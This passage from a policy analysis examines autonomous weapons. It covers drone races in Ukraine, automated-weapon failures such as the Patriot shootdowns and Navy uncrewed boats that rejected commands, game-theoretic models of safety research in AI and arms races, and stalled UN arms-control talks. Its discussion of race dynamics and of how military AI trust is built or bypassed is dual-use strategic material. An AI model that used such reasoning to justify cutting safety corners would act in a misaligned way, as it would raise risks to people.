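| Fibre-optic drones | Russia, spring 2024 | Ukraine used them widely by 2025 | About a year |
| Self-guided drones with a range of 30–200 km | Ukraine, late 2025 | Russian jamming had not caught up by July 2026 | More than six months |
| Combat video for AI developers | Ukraine, March 2026 | Russia opened its own database by October 2026 | About seven months |
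| Molniyas that pick a target | Russia, May 2026 | Ukraine shot some down in late June 2026 | Under two months |

These dates are approximate, because both armies hide new equipment for as long as they can, and a side that shoots down a few drones may not yet be able to stop most of them. Even so, most of the gaps are months rather than years. CSIS found that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to copy encrypted software, which Ukrainian firms hoped would preserve their lead. The readable code in the Molniya suggests that not every designer encrypts the software.

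A lead of a few months can decide a short war. In 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in 44 days, after Turkish TB2 and Israeli Harop drones destroyed much of Armenia's armour and air defences. People chose most of the targets, so the war is better evidence for the value of uncrewed aircraft than for that of autonomy. Azerbaijan's advantage also came as much from Armenia's lack of preparation as from the TB2. In Ukraine, the TB2 did well in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, then largely disappeared from the front once Russia had organised its air defences.

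NATO armies may be unprepared too. RSIS reports that in the 2025 Hedgehog exercise, Ukrainian drone operators playing the enemy "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and put two battalions out of action in a day. Their advantage came mainly from experience.

The evidence from Libya is weaker than its reputation. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link, but it did not document any specific death caused by a drone choosing its own target.

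### When the machine, the crew or the organisation failed

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. On 2 April, another battery's software misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution while the system was still in automatic mode, and the system fired on its own.

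The Patriot system failed first, by misclassifying both aircraft, and the equipment that should have identified them as friendly also worked badly. The crews then believed what their screens showed, but a 2005 Defense Science Board review found that the Army had trained them to do so. The training assumed a heavy missile attack, which would leave no time for doubt. The Army therefore bears much of the responsibility, because it sent these crews to a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine missiles.

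Patriot was a capable weapon that hit at least eight of those nine missiles. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 1 in 20,000, and testers would need roughly 60,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate that low.

Press reports described three accidents in US Navy trials of uncrewed boats off California in 2025. In May, more than a dozen boats running software from Anduril, an American arms company, rejected commands and stopped. In June, a boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. In July, a software fault caused one boat to stall, and another hit it and went over its deck.

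The May failure was mainly the machine's. The June and July accidents involved both software faults and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and control software from another supplier. The organisation was also partly responsible, since someone has to make sure that one company's software works on another company's boat. Anduril replied to the reports that tests are meant to find faults, which is fair, because an accident on a test range can save lives later. The July collision also points to a fault that a test with one boat would miss, because stopping is a sensible response to a software error unless another boat is coming up fast behind.

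The Pentagon's Replicator programme fell short mostly because of poor organisation. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023 to counter China's advantage in numbers. She promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and the Pentagon set aside about $1 billion over two years. By the August 2025 deadline, it had received hundreds. According to press accounts, some of the chosen systems were unreliable or unfinished, and others were too expensive or slow to build. Officials also struggled to find software that could direct drones from different makers together. The Pentagon passed the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and the administration now wants to multiply that group's budget.

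The Hornet is an American design and Ukraine uses drones of its class in large numbers, so American engineering was not what held back the Pentagon's Replicator programme. Ukraine has an advantage because it uses up drones in combat every day and its soldiers quickly learn which ones fail, while the Pentagon was choosing weapons for a war that may never happen. Replicator's defenders say it taught the department to buy faster. Perhaps it did, but it delivered too few drones to be a good start for a policy based on speed.

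### From cheap drones on land to a war at sea

Most of what the public knows about drones in Ukraine comes from people who benefit when the drones look good. Suppose two units each launch 1,000 drones. One hits with 300 and the other with 700, but both post videos of 200 hits. Viewers can't tell from the videos which unit was more successful. Successful countermeasures are just as hard to see, because an army that learns to fool its enemy's recognition software has good reason to keep quiet so that the enemy keeps using the software.

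Even honestly reported figures go out of date as both sides adapt. Evidence from the war can show that self-guidance helps a small drone hit a target chosen by a person under jamming, and that the other side usually responds within months, but not yet whether letting the machine choose the target adds any further advantage.

American planners worry most about a war with China over Taiwan, where the distances are much greater. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, several times the range of most FPV drones, and the American bases on Guam are more than 2,500 kilometres away. A warhead that destroys a truck might damage a destroyer's radar but would not sink the ship, and large warships have room for powerful jammers and many guns. Cheap drones may therefore be less useful at sea than on land. But autonomy could be more useful there, because software can pick out a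 warship on open water more easily than a tank in a village, and a link to an operator on shore is harder to maintain.

Ukraine's naval campaign gives some support to the optimists. Its explosive boats, which operators steered over satellite links, sank several Russian warships and helped drive the Black Sea Fleet away from Ukraine's coast. *From steppe to sea, a Ukrainian drone unit hunts Russian ships* (Karazy and Peleschuk, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, drone units based far inland had hit more than 180 targets at sea in recent weeks, though not all of them were ships. In the Red Sea, American warships shot down large numbers of Houthi drones and missiles from late 2023 without being hit, often using interceptors that cost far more than the drones. People or pre-set routes guided most of the drones in both campaigns, so planners can learn little from them about what a weapon that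 chooses which ships to attack would add.

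## Does research on trustworthy autonomy slow or speed an arms race?

People still choose most of the targets in today's drone wars, partly because commanders doubt that software can do so reliably. Trust-enabling research, which covers testing, monitoring, security and operator training, could give commanders better grounds for relying on the software. That might ease an arms race by making accidents rarer and reducing the temptation to rush. It might also speed the race up, because doubt helps keep these weapons out of service.

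An arms race can speed up and still become less dangerous. Better brakes let railways run faster trains with fewer crashes. Similarly, research on trustworthy autonomy could lead two countries to field autonomous weapons sooner, in response to each other, while lowering the chance that one of those weapons causes a disaster.

### How it could slow a race

Research on trustworthy autonomy could slow an arms race by preventing accidents that would alarm a rival. Suppose testers discover that a patrol drone mistakes sunlight on water for a rocket flame. If they fix the software before the drone fires on a foreign patrol, the foreign government has one less reason to order a drone swarm of its own. But a drone that kills its own side's soldiers is more likely to slow the programme that built it, so research that prevents such accidents could speed up the race.

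Research can also reduce the delay that caution causes. Officials whose programme needs ten months of trials to prove its weapon reliable will be tempted to skip them if a rival seems close. If better simulators and red teams can supply equally good evidence in two months, skipping the tests saves only two months, and fewer officials will think that worth the risk.

Research on trustworthy autonomy also makes waiting useful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies racing to build advanced AI. In the model, each month of delay prolongs exposure to the dangerous systems already in use, but it also gives safety researchers time to learn things that make later systems safer. If they learn nothing, the delay only adds exposure. Similarly, a government has little reason to postpone fielding drones by six months unless its engineers can say what they would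 find out in that time.

Finally, rivals might adopt similar tests, which would give each more confidence that the other's drones would not open fire by mistake. This depends on whether they would share their methods at all.

### How it could speed one up

The Defense Science Board called trust "core" to wider use of autonomy, and it intended its main recommendations both to build trust and to speed up the Pentagon's progress. It also proposed experiments, such as one using underwater vehicles that clear mines by themselves, to win over the troops as well as prove the systems' military value.

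Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how research could remove obstacles to fully autonomous weapons. The company objected to them mainly because current models were too unreliable, and better reliability would have resolved that objection.

More reliable weapons may also be politically easier to use. The Board asked whether autonomous systems that spared soldiers and bystanders might leave the United States "less deterred" from pursuing its foreign policy aims. It listed this among several difficult questions and did not say whether the change would be welcome, but a rival's planners would probably find it alarming.

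The last step is the rival's response. Kempkey and colleagues report that after drones proved decisive in Ukraine, armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems, defences against drones and AI for command. This is good evidence that militaries react to success in battle, but weaker evidence that they react to research on reliability, which is much harder to see. For example, a foreign intelligence service can use photographs of a parade to count drones, but not to tell whether their software now makes half as many mistakes.

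This argument depends on distrust being what holds the weapons back, and often something else does. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, for example, fell short mostly because of poor organisation. And a government that treats delay as the greater risk, as the Pentagon has since January 2026, need not wait for research that would make its weapons trustworthy.

### Trust as a means of legitimation

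Some scholars think the language of trust helps to get these weapons accepted. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), in *Critical Military Studies*, examines American, British and Australian defence documents. It builds on the work of Maja Zehfuss, a political theorist who argued that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war instead of restraining it. The article makes a similar claim about trust, arguing that once officials ask only how to build a trustworthy weapon, they stop asking whom they would use it against and for what purpose.

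Several of the documents fit this reading well. A Pentagon strategy for responsible AI says that trust "enables rapid adoption" of new technology. Britain's defence ministry wanted to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust did not "impede" its development of AI, and wrote that it had to be ethical "and be seen to be ethical". The Australian Army's plan calls its last stage of development "Trusted Autonomy", a name that seems to assume trust will come with the machines.

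An American naval advisory committee wrote in 2017 that adversaries were almost certainly willing to tolerate less trust in autonomous systems than the United States was. This is a convenient argument for going ahead, because building the weapons looks responsible if the other side will build them with less care. The Australian documents make much the same comparison with authoritarian governments and terrorists.

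*Trusting technology to wage war* acknowledges that none of this shows that talk of trust changed a decision or persuaded an audience. Officials may hope that it will speed adoption, but it may not. The critique also applies better to statements than to engineering. A monitor that disarms a drone when it strays out of its area does so whatever its funders' motives.

Still, the critics have identified a real limit of testing. A test can show that a drone attacks only tanks, but not whether the war is justified or whether an army that trusts its drones will send them somewhere it would not have sent soldiers.

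### Armstrong's race to build the first AI

Theorists have used formal models to study the choice between speed and safety. Most of these models concern advanced AI or dangerous technology in general, not drones, but the choice is similar.

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

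A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which are 1 in *n* if there are *n* teams. At equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice, the benefit equals the cost:

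*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. When μ = 1 and two teams are bitter enemies, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues do not treat safety research separately, but its effect follows from their equations. Suppose research halves the score a team gives up for each unit of safety. Mathematically this is the same as doubling μ. For two teams with the greatest enmity, the chance of disaster then changes as follows:

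| What each team knows | Before the research (μ = 1) | After it (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

When research makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage, the danger falls, whatever the teams know. This is the best theoretical support for the view that trustworthy autonomy would ease an arms race.

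### Risk compensation and the performance ceiling

Robert Trager and four colleagues later developed a model with less comforting implications. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built an interactive version with Trager and explained it in plain language. They begin by asking why AI systems might be as risky as before a few years after researchers discover a low-cost way to make them safer and share it with everyone.

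Research on trustworthy autonomy can speed an arms race through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Suppose a new monitor halves the chance that a patrolling drone attacks the wrong vehicle in any given hour. A commander can keep the same patrols and halve the number of wrongful attacks, or fly the drones for twice as long and destroy more enemy vehicles with as many wrongful attacks as before. The second choice is hard to resist if a rival is doing the same.

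According to Modeling Cooperation, people who use seat belts and bicycle helmets usually offset only part of the added safety by taking more risks. Competition can lead people to offset more of it.

The effect stops at a performance ceiling, where more performance is impossible or costs too much. Better software can't keep a drone in the air longer if it already flies until its battery runs out, so all of the improvement goes into safety. The people who gain most from safety research may therefore be the least cautious, since they are already at the ceiling, while cautious people still have room to take more risks.

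This seems to contradict Armstrong's model, in which making safety easier to achieve always helped. The results differ because two kinds of work that people call "safety research" have opposite effects on what a side gains by taking a little more risk. Faster trials reduce the time a programme saves by skipping them, so skipping them becomes less tempting. A monitor that makes each extra hour of patrol less risky makes longer patrols more tempting.

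Research can even increase the total risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker and safer one, or wait. In one example, where enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead, both can hold back if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it. If the chance is below about 17%, both use it at every stage.

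Reducing the powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% therefore increases the overall danger, because the states stop holding back from using it. Only much larger reductions bring the overall danger back down. When the states are more hostile to each other, they are more willing to use the powerful version even when it is very risky, so making it safer is more likely to help.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. They wrote that major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial progress might persuade governments the weapons were safe enough. That was a fair worry in 2022, but it is weaker now because Russia already appears to be using drones that pick their own targets.

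Modeling Cooperation considers a full reversal, in which safety research raises total risk, to be highly unlikely in practice. In the version of the model they describe, it happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Partial compensation does not require these conditions.

Nuclear weapons offer a rough parallel. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could set one off without a code. The locks made unauthorised use much less likely. They also answered one of the main objections to keeping the weapons there, and the United States added more weapons there for years afterwards. It might have done so without the locks, so the example illustrates how risk compensation could work but doesn't prove that it did.

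### An illustration: two sides and one disaster

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Two sides choose how much performance, *x* and *y*, to demand from their autonomous weapons, for example by letting them search wider areas for longer. The first side wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), so if it demands twice as much as its rival, it wins two times in three.

More performance also makes a shared disaster more likely. The chance of avoiding one is exp(−(*x* + *y*)/*a*), where *a* is the level of assurance. This chance starts at 100% when both sides demand nothing and shrinks as they demand more, but it shrinks more slowly when assurance is high. Winning without a disaster is worth 1. Losing is worth 0, and so is a disaster. The first side's expected payoff is therefore:

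*x*/(*x* + *y*) × exp(−(*x* + *y*)/*a*)

To find its best choice, take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to *x* and set the result to zero:

1/*x* − 1/(*x* + *y*) − 1/*a* = 0

The first two terms are the gain from being more likely to win, and the third is the added risk. The other side faces the same problem, so at equilibrium *x* = *y*. The equation becomes 1/(2*x*) = 1/*a*, which gives *x* = *y* = *a*/2.

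Total performance is then *a*, and the chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−1), or 37%. The risk of disaster is therefore 63% whatever the level of assurance. If researchers double *a*, both sides double their performance, which cancels the entire safety gain.

Neither side gains from this. When *a* is 10, each chooses 5 and has an 18% chance of winning without a disaster. If both held themselves to 1, each would have a 41% chance. But a side that expected its rival to choose 1 could raise its own chance to 50% by choosing 2.7. The rival knows this, so restraint doesn't last without some way of enforcing it.

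Now suppose that neither side can get more than 10 units of performance out of its weapons:

| Level of assurance (*a*) | Performance each side chooses | Disaster risk with a ceiling of 10 | Disaster risk with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 63% | 63% |
| 20 | 10 | 63% | 63% |
| 40 | 10 | 39% | 63% |
| 80 | 10 | 22% | 63% |

The first doubling of assurance makes neither side safer, because both respond by speeding up. Once they can go no faster, every further improvement makes them safer. Someone who judged the research by its first results would think it useless and might cancel it just before it began to improve safety.

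Research can also raise the limit on how widely autonomous weapons can be usefully deployed. Software that recognises targets more reliably may let a drone work in places where it was no use before. If each doubling of assurance also doubled that limit, the risk would never fall.

### Is the disaster really shared, and really total?

The least realistic assumption for weapons is that a disaster leaves the winner with nothing. That might be true of a nuclear war, but a drone that hits an ambulance or sinks a patrol boat does terrible harm without destroying the military value of the drone fleet.

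Suppose the winner keeps half of the prize after a disaster. In the toy case, each side then wants more performance however dangerous it is, so both go to the ceiling. Keeping even an eighth of the prize is enough to cause this. With a ceiling of 10 and assurance of 10, the risk of disaster is 86%, but now the first doubling of assurance does help, cutting the risk to 63%, and the next cuts it to 39%. Sides that care less about disaster choose more dangerous performance to begin with, which leaves less room for assurance research to push them higher.

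The argument that safety research is futile is strongest for the gravest dangers, such as autonomous systems that might threaten nuclear forces, where fear of catastrophe restrains both sides. Fear of ordinary accidents restrains them less, so better engineering is more likely to bring a net gain in safety.

Whether the harm is shared matters less. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts only the state that caused it, and found that safer technology could still increase the total risk.

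Who can cause the disaster matters more. In Armstrong's model only the winner can, because the losers never build anything, but two armies in a crisis would both have drones in the air. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled races for a dangerous military technology and found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions come to matter more relative to the winner's. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it is less careful.

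The same model suggests that a state that cares a lot about avoiding disasters takes fewer precautions when its opponent cares little about them than when its opponent shares its concern. This gives some support to planners who fear rivals with looser rules, though the model describes how their own side would lower its standards.

The models' assumption of a single prize also fits drone warfare poorly, because most of the leads that Russia and Ukraine have gained over each other lasted only months. Emery-Xu and colleagues call a race decisive if a small lead in performance usually wins it, and they find that less decisive races are generally safer because cutting corners gains so little. Judging by the evidence from Ukraine, the models probably exaggerate the pressure to cut corners in a long war, though they may fit better in a crisis that one surprise attack could settle.

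### What if the sides don't know how good the weapons are?

In the toy case both sides know the true level of assurance. Suppose instead that both believe it is 20 when it is really 10. Each will choose a performance of 10, which would carry a 63% risk if they were right, but the actual risk is 86%. An enthusiastic report is enough to make trust exceed trustworthiness in this way, even if the weapons don't change.

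Too little trust lowers the risk. If both sides believe assurance is 5 when it is 10, the risk is only 39%. In the toy case, calibrated trust is therefore safer than overconfidence but more dangerous than excessive doubt. The toy case leaves out what real commanders lose by not using weapons that work.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capabilities often increases the danger, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the effect depends on how decisive the race is. Openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy in a less decisive race, since a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble, but it can be more dangerous in a highly decisive one.

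The missile gap shows how secrecy can be dangerous. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to discourage the Americans. Instead, American officials, who could not check the claim, feared they were behind, and by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles. If drone warfare is also less decisive than it looks, as the short-lived leads in Ukraine suggest, letting a rival know how well one's weapons work may be safer than leaving it to guess.

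### What if only one side has the research?

In the toy case with no ceiling, suppose research raises one side's assurance from 10 to 40 while its rival's stays at 10. That side raises its performance from 5 to 13.3 and now wins two-thirds of the time. The rival raises its performance from 5 to 6.7 to limit its losses, although its weapons are no safer. The overall risk of disaster stays at 63%, but the rival's weapons now account for two-thirds of the danger.

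This is how safety research could provoke a race even if everyone involved had good intentions. Noticing that it is losing more often would be enough to make a rival respond, even if it didn't misread the research as hostile.

The results are slightly better with a ceiling of 10, where the risk is 58% if only one side has the research and 39% if both do. A country that wants the full benefit of its own safety research therefore has some reason to want its enemy to have the research too, though any defence ministry will find this hard to accept.

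A very large advantage might be safer than a moderate one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the same formula for winning as the toy case, but its competitors also buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If one competitor gets computing power cheaply enough, it can win easily and still be careful, and the risk of disaster can fall almost to zero. A small discount can raise that risk if systems become much harder to make safe as they become more powerful, because the extra computing power then adds more to performance than to safety. No country has such a large lead in autonomous weapons, and a country that tried to build one might have to pass through a more dangerous stage first.

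### Do people behave as the models predict?

Some experimental evidence comes from a study of AI development, not weapons. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

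If people compensated strongly for risk, those facing a risk of at most 60% should have cut corners more often than those facing 90%, but the planned comparison found no significant difference. A separate measure of the players' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. This is some evidence against the toy case, where people take enough extra risk to cancel any gain in safety.

The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain because it was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move.

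If governments behave like these players, a rival's actions will matter more to them than how safe the technology is. Making drones more reliable would then do little to slow or speed up a race, unless the rival could see that it was leading to more drones. But the players were individuals in a short game with modest stakes, and they didn't have to persuade a military procurement office.

Gan's model of AI companies also separates safety from speed. It starts from an illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe if three companies race. Requiring each company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance to about 54%. A common limit on how much they put into advancing their systems lowers it to about 4%. In this model, safety work makes the race less dangerous but barely reduces the companies' incentive to hurry. Similarly, the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons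 examines them one at a time and doesn't limit how many the armed forces may field, or how fast.

### Which kinds of research are most likely to help

The models represent assurance as a single number, but the research behind it takes many forms. Looking for faults and training operators seem the most likely to reduce the danger without adding much to the race. Efforts to reassure the public seem the most likely to add to the race without reducing the danger much. These judgements are based on how each kind of work would take effect, since nobody has compared the effects directly.

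Fault-finding is valuable because it often uncovers problems that justify delay. A red team that discovers that a painted pattern can blind a drone, for example, gives its own side a reason to wait. In the toy case, two sides that wrongly believe their assurance is 20 would cut the risk from 86% to 63% just by learning that it is 10. Testers slow fielding if they have the power to stop a programme, but if they can only send the engineers a list of repairs, they probably speed it up, because each repair removes an objection.

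Security research is harder to judge. Work that prevents an enemy from blocking the stop command or taking over the drone makes the weapon easier to control without threatening anyone. It also makes it harder for a third party to stage an incident between two rivals. But research that helps a drone recognise decoys and keep working despite jamming takes away the other side's cheapest defences. A neighbouring country that had planned to rely on jammers may then decide to buy its own drones.

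Operator training helps people notice when a weapon is leaving the conditions it can handle, and it is unlikely to alarm foreign analysts. It helps less when a drone is out of contact, because nobody can act on what they notice, though good training can still improve the decision to launch. The main risk is that an army will give each operator ten drones instead of two because its operators are trained. This is another case of risk compensation, but one the army could easily measure.

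Public reassurance raises trust without changing the weapon. Jensen and colleagues model competitors who differ in how hard they think safety is to achieve, and those who think it is easy believe they can spend less on it. A campaign that persuades ministers and voters that autonomous weapons are safe could reduce safety spending in a defence budget in the same way. Critics of trust as legitimation have their strongest case here. Publishing failure rates is different, because the figures might be bad and support might fall. One way to tell information from advertising is to ask whether any result would have led the ministry to say that the weapon was not ready.

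### What would settle the question

Nobody appears to have measured whether research on trustworthy autonomy makes countries race faster or slower. A first step would be to measure how much armies change their behaviour when a weapon becomes more reliable. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 missions and an army flies 2,000 missions a year, so it can expect two wrongful attacks a year. New software then reduces the rate to one in 4,000. If the army now flies 4,000 missions a year, it can expect one wrongful attack. At 8,000 missions it can expect two again, and above that it can expect more than it did before the software improved.

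Armed forces could collect these figures. They would need to record failures, numbers of missions and the limits that commanders set on area, time and type of target, before and after each major improvement. The Senate committee's proposed repository of failures and near misses would supply some of this data. Without the number of missions, though, a fall in accidents could reflect either better drones or less use of them.

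Approval records would show whether distrust is the obstacle to fielding autonomous weapons. If officials turned weapons down for lack of evidence and later approved them because a new test supplied that evidence, the research sped up fielding. If they approved the weapons without it, the research could at most have made them safer. Most of these records are secret, but a government could let cleared researchers study them and publish the number of cases of each kind.

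The rival's response is the hardest part to observe. Researchers would need to check whether foreign budgets and orders change after announcements about reliability as well as about new weapons. China's military procurement requests might have helped, but they are no longer online.

A wargame would be quicker and much cheaper. It could let teams choose how much autonomy to use, as in RAND's 2020 game, and assign them to groups at random, as in Lin-Greenberg's games. Half of the teams would be told that their drones fail once in 100 missions, and the other half once in 10,000. Researchers would then record how much freedom each team gives its drones and how its opponents respond.

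## Can rivals limit autonomous weapons or share safety methods?

Two rivals may both be safer if they limit autonomous weapons, but each has to believe that the other will do the same. Diplomats have been trying since 2014 to give them reason to believe it, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue until 2028.

### Where the talks stand

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states act only by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

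On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on a report, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the contents the following week, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report includes a description of the weapons under discussion, a requirement for human control and judgment, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. The description is progress, because NSCAI had complained in 2021 that states could not even agree on a definition.

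The rest of the text is weaker than many states wanted. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Campaigners quoted in Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* blamed the United States, Russia and their allies.

The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to turn the report into a treaty. A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording shrank during the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but other accounts give the same final text.

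| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

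Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write its text, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Half empty seems closer, because the consensus rule will still let a government that rejected the word "negotiate" in 2026 reject the word "binding" in 2028. The convention also has a poor record. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting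 by the Guardian, notes that it has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although members did agree in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded munitions.

No state can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, but the resolutions aren't binding. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for that one and against a successor in 2025. In October 2026 a committee of the Assembly approved another with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These votes show that most governments want rules, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the governments that build the weapons would follow them.

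Voluntary agreements have lost support too. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. A year and a half later, 61 endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

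The United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It calls on states to test military AI throughout its life cycle, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 countries endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. The first version included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons, which was removed before other states endorsed the declaration in November 2023.

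### What the main governments want

The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty and would largely leave each state to apply the existing laws of war itself, according to JURIST and to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In March its delegates objected to the phrase "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which is close to the language of Directive 3000.09. The United States had declined to sign a voluntary text in Spain a month earlier, which makes its stated preference for voluntary norms less persuasive.

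Russia told the September meeting that the laws of war already fully cover these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for restricting them in advance. It also argued that they could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that people should control the weapons but wants each state to decide how. It called the convention, where it has a veto, the best possible forum and said that moving the issue elsewhere would be counterproductive.

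China said that it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. China gives up little by taking this friendlier-sounding position. It has offered to ban only weapons that hardly any general would want, and it doesn't have to object to stronger texts while Russia and the United States are doing so.

**The states that want a treaty** are numerous and varied. In October, 50 of them called for a strict negotiating mandate and proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. They included France, Germany and Italy, which all have large arms industries, but not Britain. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push at the conference. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces how the number of countries willing to negotiate on the expert group's draft rose from 42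 to more than 70 in a year. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 at the conference, but that figure includes states that were only "open to" a binding instrument.

Everyone in these talks says that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether those laws are specific enough. Existing law forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to their military benefit. It doesn't specify how long a drone may search for targets by itself, how close to a town it may do so, or whether it may target people at all. Austria fears that without common answers each country will invent its own, while Russia sees this freedom as an advantage.

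### Why inspectors can't count autonomous drones

Arms control has worked best for things that inspectors can see or measure. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the two looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. The Soviet Union couldn't change that difference quickly, and the measurement revealed few secrets.

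A drone offers nothing comparable to measure. If its camera finds a truck, marks it on a screen and waits for an operator to press a button, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. An engineer can make it autonomous by deleting the instruction to wait, which leaves the airframe, camera, radio and warhead unchanged.

So inspectors would have to examine the software, though they would need to check only a small sample. If a country had 10,000 drones and 5% of them carried forbidden software, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those drones (1 − 0.95^60). But the country could load different software the day after passing an inspection, whereas rebuilding a banned missile force would take months or years.

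Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. On a later visit, they could check that the fingerprint still matched without reading the code again. A match would prove that the software was unchanged, but not that it was harmless. An army that updates its drones every two weeks would also need 26 inspections a year for each type of drone.

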